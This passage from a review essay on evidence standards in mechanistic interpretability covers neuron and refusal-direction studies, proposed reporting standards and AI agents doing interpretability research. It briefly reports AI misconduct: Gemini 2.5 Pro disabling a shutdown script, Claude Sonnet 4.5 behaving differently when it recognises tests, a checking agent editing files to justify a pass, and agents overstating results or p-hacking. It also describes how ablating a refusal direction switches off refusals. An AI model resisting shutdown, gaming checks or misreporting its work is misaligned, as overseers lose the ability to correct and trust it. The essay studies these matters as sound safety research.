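The 7.8% figure also depended on what Tigges and colleagues counted. They left one expert, which is active on every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, and ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%.

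These results can count for or against the original claim, depending on how it is stated. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, but following everything that matters on one token means reading twenty times as many neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Neither figure shows whether the neurons are understandable, so the retest's evidence does not fully support its title. The next planned part is a study of the 90% claim itself.

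Shone and Dunlap (2026) separately tested what neurons do to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, though the two inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's claim with work from outside Goodfire and on a different model. Their claim is narrower than his, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without ever contributing both at once.

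### Findings that held in many models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested their claim much more widely from the start, on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, much as Tan and colleagues built their steering vectors. In every model, removing this direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

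By the earlier formula, 13 successes put the upper bound on the failure rate at 21%. But the models came from only four developers, and if models from the same developer always agree, the bound rises to 53%. Most developers also train their chat models to refuse in similar ways, so the result might not carry over to a model that learned to refuse in another way. Arditi and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each model, so only the method for finding a direction generalises.

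Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as whole regions of such directions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found another direction that represents whether the model judges a request to be harmful. Moving along the refusal direction tends to make a model refuse without changing that judgement. Testing 13 models gave good evidence that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off. The tests couldn't show that there was only one, because they all used the same method, which looks for a single direction in each model.

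Circuits can also keep their general form while their parts change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked circuits for several simple tasks, including the one with two names, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities and the kinds of attention head behind them appeared after similar amounts of training text at every size. Individual heads sometimes lost their role and others took it over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. A claim that a particular head copies the name could therefore become false during training even though some head still copied it. All these models share one design and one training dataset, so the study provides much more evidence about size and training time than about other kinds of variation.

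Fine-tuning also seems to preserve much of the original model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with their originals neuron by neuron and report that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. They used these comparisons to help an auditor find behaviours that someone had trained into a model and hidden. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Much of what a researcher learned from the original model may therefore apply to a fine-tuned version, but the researcher still needs to check, because fine-tuning may have changed the very behaviour they are studying.

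### Models that outsiders can't open

All these comparisons use models with public weights. Outsiders can prompt a closed commercial model and read its replies, but they can't record its activations, train a probe or autoencoder on them, or remove a direction. Often they don't know its architecture either. In a post, testingthewaters points out that this leaves it unknown whether the neuron methods work on such models, but considers it fairly reasonable to expect that some of the work would transfer.

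Size is becoming less of an obstacle to comparison. Cammarata reports results similar to those for Qwen3-32B in open models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Differences in design and training are harder to address, and the modular addition results show that changing attention or width can alter the procedure a network learns. Under the earlier formula, a hundred successes in open models give no bound for closed ones, because the sample included no closed models. Developers of closed models can run the tests themselves, as Lindsey and colleagues did on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outside researchers can't repeat them on the same model.

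## Proposed standards of evidence and the objections to them

Drawing random texts, running a null comparison and testing other models each guard against only one kind of mistake. In late 2025 and 2026, several teams proposed standards meant to catch more than one kind. Some of these standards would change what a paper has to report about its evidence, while others would judge an explanation by whether it helps someone do something.

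### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Patching can change a model's output through a dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2. A researcher who concludes from a patch that the model uses a direction is therefore assuming that the patch didn't activate such a pathway. Economists call this an identification assumption, meaning a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out one causal conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that economists routinely state these assumptions and interpretability researchers almost never do. They want papers to meet five requirements:

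1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about association.
2. If it is about causes, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what remains of the conclusions if key assumptions fail.

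Wang and colleagues would have had to list three assumptions for the name circuit in GPT-2: that the circuit contains every route to the right name, that patching doesn't activate another route, and that the difference in scores captures the behaviour they wanted to explain. Reviewers could then have asked about dormant pathways before anyone found one.

Lin and Liu also surveyed existing papers, beginning with ten chosen to cover different methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight at least partly substituted a score such as faithfulness for a causal argument. One person did all the coding, and some of it looks harsh. For example, Wang and colleagues' paper was coded as having no test that could have contradicted its claim, although its completeness test checked directly whether the circuit leaves out a route.

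In a larger survey of 30 papers, two coders again found no section on assumptions. But they had read only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. An abstract can't show whether the main text has such a section, so this result is almost no evidence about how common these sections are. Lin and Liu say their position doesn't depend on the counts, and the argument for disclosure is sound without them.

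Disclosure helps most when a causal claim depends on one kind of intervention. It helps less with selected examples, because a paper could list every assumption behind a patching result and still show only the prompts where patching worked. Researchers can also avoid the requirements by describing their results as associations, which is fine if the evidence shows only an association. Lin and Liu accept that some papers would fill the section with boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that the assumptions and tests are substantive.

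### Declaring the task and testing against nulls

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They want researchers to begin by declaring a task with three parts: the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation *e* is then

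*L*(*e*) = average over all questions *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer given by *e*)

For flattery, each question could be how much M's flattery falls on a given prompt when we zero a given latent. Each candidate explanation could name one latent as the source of all the flattery, and *D* could be the gap between the predicted and measured fall. If even the best candidate has a large error, no single latent explains M's flattery, however well the latent's label fits. If forty candidates do equally well, the researchers should report all forty instead of choosing one.

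Méloux and colleagues also want papers to report how much the result varies with the data, seed and settings, compare the result with explicit nulls, and state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Papers don't have to use the notation. Researchers could still choose a task that suits their favourite explanation, but readers would be able to see that they had.

Much of this takes little extra work. Researchers can often build a null from an existing model by shuffling labels, randomising one block of layers or rotating the activations at random, and they can measure sampling variation with saved activations. Twenty null runs are enough to reach *p* = 1/21, or about 0.048, if the real model beats all twenty.

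Following their survey of genomics papers, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, arranged seven guidelines by the effort they require:

- **Low effort:** Use at least three different kinds of method. Compare the explanations with random scores and shuffled sequences. Choose the metrics before looking at any explanations, and report the results for every test sequence.
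- **Moderate effort:** Mask the letters ranked as most important and check that the prediction falls more than it does with random masking. Repeat the tests on different kinds of sequence.
- **High effort:** Run laboratory experiments on targets sampled from the whole range of scores. Register the targets in advance and publish the failures.

Zhou and colleagues would make the low-effort tier mandatory. This would address cherry-picking more directly than the other proposals, because researchers who present a few striking examples would also have to say how they chose them and how typical the examples are.

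They also recommend stopping if the methods strongly disagree or do little better than random scores. This rule has no numerical threshold, and a strict version could discard good explanations. In their own comparison, the five methods often disagreed, but all of them located the binding site of the protein CTCF reasonably well when applied to the most accurate model.

### Judging explanations by their use

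Another approach is to judge an explanation by its usefulness. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now checks its work on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet study directly, such as detecting deception in future models. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning.

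The team changed course partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with few active latents, but couldn't tell how useful a lower error was. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it found that classifiers built on latents mostly didn't generalise better than ordinary probes.

In another project, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown instruction took priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

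In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They look at how precisely a paper describes an action and how well it tests that action. A method for changing a model should be compared with prompting and fine-tuning, since beating other interpretability methods may not mean much. The method should also work in other settings and leave the model's unrelated abilities intact. Researchers should test whether explanations meant for users improve those users' decisions, which is close to testing teachability.

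#### What a useful result proves

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

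This was useful because it gave the auditors a reason to distrust the 0%. It doesn't prove that the vector represents only awareness of being evaluated. Google DeepMind points out that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check.

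*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Its results on two models and five traits agree with Braun's finding that vectors pointing in different directions can steer a behaviour about equally well.

Suppose subtracting a vector halves M's flattery. If subtracting random vectors of the same length doesn't, the effect depends on the vector's direction. If telling M not to flatter reduces flattery less, the vector is worth using. Neither result would show that "flattery" is the right label for the vector, and the label could still be right if the instruction worked better.

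Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. For example, a lie detector that detects only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. A useful result supports an explanation when that explanation predicted it and competing explanations predicted something else.

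Claims of usefulness also need ordinary controls. Orgad and colleagues cite a study that taught chess concepts to grandmasters as an example of well-validated work, although it had only four players and no control group.

The proposals have different strengths, so a paper could follow one of them closely and still make a mistake that another would have exposed:

| Proposal | Most likely to expose | Could miss |
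|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | A causal claim that depends on one kind of intervention | Selected examples |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Results that a random network also yields or that change with the sample | A label that people can't learn from |
| Zhou and colleagues | Selected examples and reliance on one method | A finding that holds in only one model |
| Google DeepMind | A finding that makes no difference to any task | A useful intervention with the wrong label |
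| Orgad and colleagues | Benefits to users that nobody has tested | A useful intervention with the wrong label |

### Objections to stricter standards

Strict standards might discourage exploration. One reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that researchers will make fewer important discoveries if they have to justify their work by predicting its uses. The reader asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin doing this before they had invented their theories. Google DeepMind's team thinks the objection might be right and wants some of the field to do undirected research. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when a researcher wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

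The best reply is that standards of evidence apply to claims, so they needn't restrict exploration. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework, and a researcher who spends months following strange latents can publish the results as hypotheses. This reply doesn't fully answer the objection to Google DeepMind's advice, which includes looking for signs of progress after about two weeks. That rule governs which projects to continue, and an important but slow project could fail it.

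Cost is a more practical problem. Few teams can afford to retrain a large language model from several seeds, or to repeat a long analysis on a dozen models. This doesn't reduce the evidence a broad claim needs, but a team can always limit its claim to the model it studied. If it wants to claim more, it can start with random samples and null runs on one model, and study further models only if the claim survives.

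Some claims need evidence from only one case, and researchers shouldn't have to test a hundred models to support them. Suppose a user has tricked a model into answering a harmful request, and researchers find a change to its activations that makes it refuse the same prompt. Joshi and colleagues would accept this as evidence about that run, but not about other prompts. The researchers don't need a random sample, but they need controls, such as showing that other changes of the same size don't alter the answer. They should also say whether they let later layers respond to the change or held them fixed, because this choice may affect the result.

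The deepest objection is that there may be no single true explanation. If two circuits reproduce a model's behaviour equally well, asking which one is real may be a mistake. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone who believes in one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, while someone who doesn't can report every explanation that fits. Either way, experiments can rule out many candidates. If ten circuits fit equally well and all contain the same attention head, the evidence for that head is much stronger than the evidence for any one circuit.

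The set may also shrink when researchers try a new kind of experiment. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to find which of two iron filings is magnetised when both look and weigh the same. How far the set needs to shrink depends on the purpose. A classifier can work with any version of a representation that keeps two classes separable, but someone editing a single fact needs to isolate that fact from the others.

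### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can now design and run interpretability experiments, which could make either selective reporting or thorough testing easier. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. They gave it the components of circuits from six published analyses, including the name circuit in GPT-2, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component. When a second model compared its descriptions with those of the human experts, the agent seemed competitive. A simpler system that read a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well.

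Agreement with published work turned out to be a poor measure of success, partly because the published labels may be wrong. For example, an agent would have lost marks for rejecting experts' description of one head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token. In a test on 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention from that head only 42% of the time.

The agent may also have remembered the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed specific heads and their functions. It hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and its descriptions there were imperfect, so the researchers could easily have missed this. To find out whether it was using the evidence at all, they replaced each experimental result with

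(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. At lower values, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because enough of the real pattern remained.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score how well an agent had grouped the heads, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the name circuit in GPT-2, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. But the test can't detect a wrong label, because two interchangeable heads could both be misdescribed.

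*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that checks research by rerunning a project's code, comparing the results with the report and testing whether the findings generalise. In a trial on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people, it found 67 of the 87 faults that human reviewers had identified and 51 that they had missed. The reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the agent typically took less than half an hour on the AI projects and about an hour on the human ones. The comparison of faults somewhat favours the agent, because each project had one human reviewer but three agent runs, and a fault counted if any run reported it.

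Some of the faults were serious. One research agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported a hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another calculated a score from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on the full dataset, so the shortcut hadn't inflated it, but a reader of the report couldn't have known that. The checking agent also had faults, and in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

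Studies of other kinds of research show both effects of automation. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading agents refused to select favourable results in one setting, but in another they p-hacked in up to 100% of cases, trying different analyses until one was statistically significant. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built an agent that reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 medical papers. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents can produce publishable claims faster than anyone can verify them, and recommends using agents to look for evidence against claims instead.

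Automation makes both selective reporting and full testing easier. An agent can quickly run a hundred tests on pure noise, and a paper that reports only the one significant result will look convincing. But researchers can log everything an agent runs, which is much harder with a person's abandoned ideas. If they publish the full log, readers can see how many tests were run and correct for them.

### Auditing the flattery claim

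The twenty texts that most activated latent 4,217 were all full of compliments. That observation supports only the weakest of the claims below. The right-hand column gives the smallest set of tests that would reasonably support each one, which is less than proof:

| Wording | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| "The twenty texts that most activate latent 4,217 are flattering." | None beyond the original observation |
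| "Most texts that activate latent 4,217 are flattering." | A random sample of activating texts, judged by people who can't see how active the latent was |
| "Latent 4,217 detects flattery." | The random sample, plus flattering texts found without using the latent and similar texts that don't flatter, from several collections |
| "M learned in training to detect flattery with latent 4,217." | The tests for detection, plus the same analysis on copies of M with random weights |
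| "M uses latent 4,217 to flatter users in customer-service chats." | Zeroing the latent on new chats reduces flattery more than zeroing equally active latents does, and leaves ordinary politeness unchanged |
| "M uses latent 4,217 whenever it flatters." | The same zeroing test on other tasks, wordings and languages, with results for each kind of prompt |
| "M represents flattery with latent 4,217." | The tests for detection, plus zeroing and raising the latent on new kinds of text, with specific effects on flattery and none on enthusiasm |
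| "Latent 4,217 is M's mechanism for flattery." | The zeroing test on varied prompts, with almost no flattery left, plus a search for other routes that finds none |
| "The label 'flattery' teaches people what latent 4,217 detects." | Two random groups study the same examples, and the group that also gets the label predicts new activations better |
| "Language models have a flattery latent." | The tests for detection on independently trained models from several developers, with two dictionaries per model and a search rule fixed in advance |

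A claim can fail one of these tests and still pass the others. Even if zeroing the latent made no difference, the latent could be an excellent detector of flattery, and people could learn from its label.

The tests for "represents" are the most open to dispute. Joshi and colleagues would also want evidence that the latent acts as a variable in M's own computation, so that changing it together with other variables has the combined effect that an account of M's algorithm predicts. Nobody has such an account for flattery, but researchers could already test the claim that "M uses latent 4,217 to flatter users in customer-service chats".
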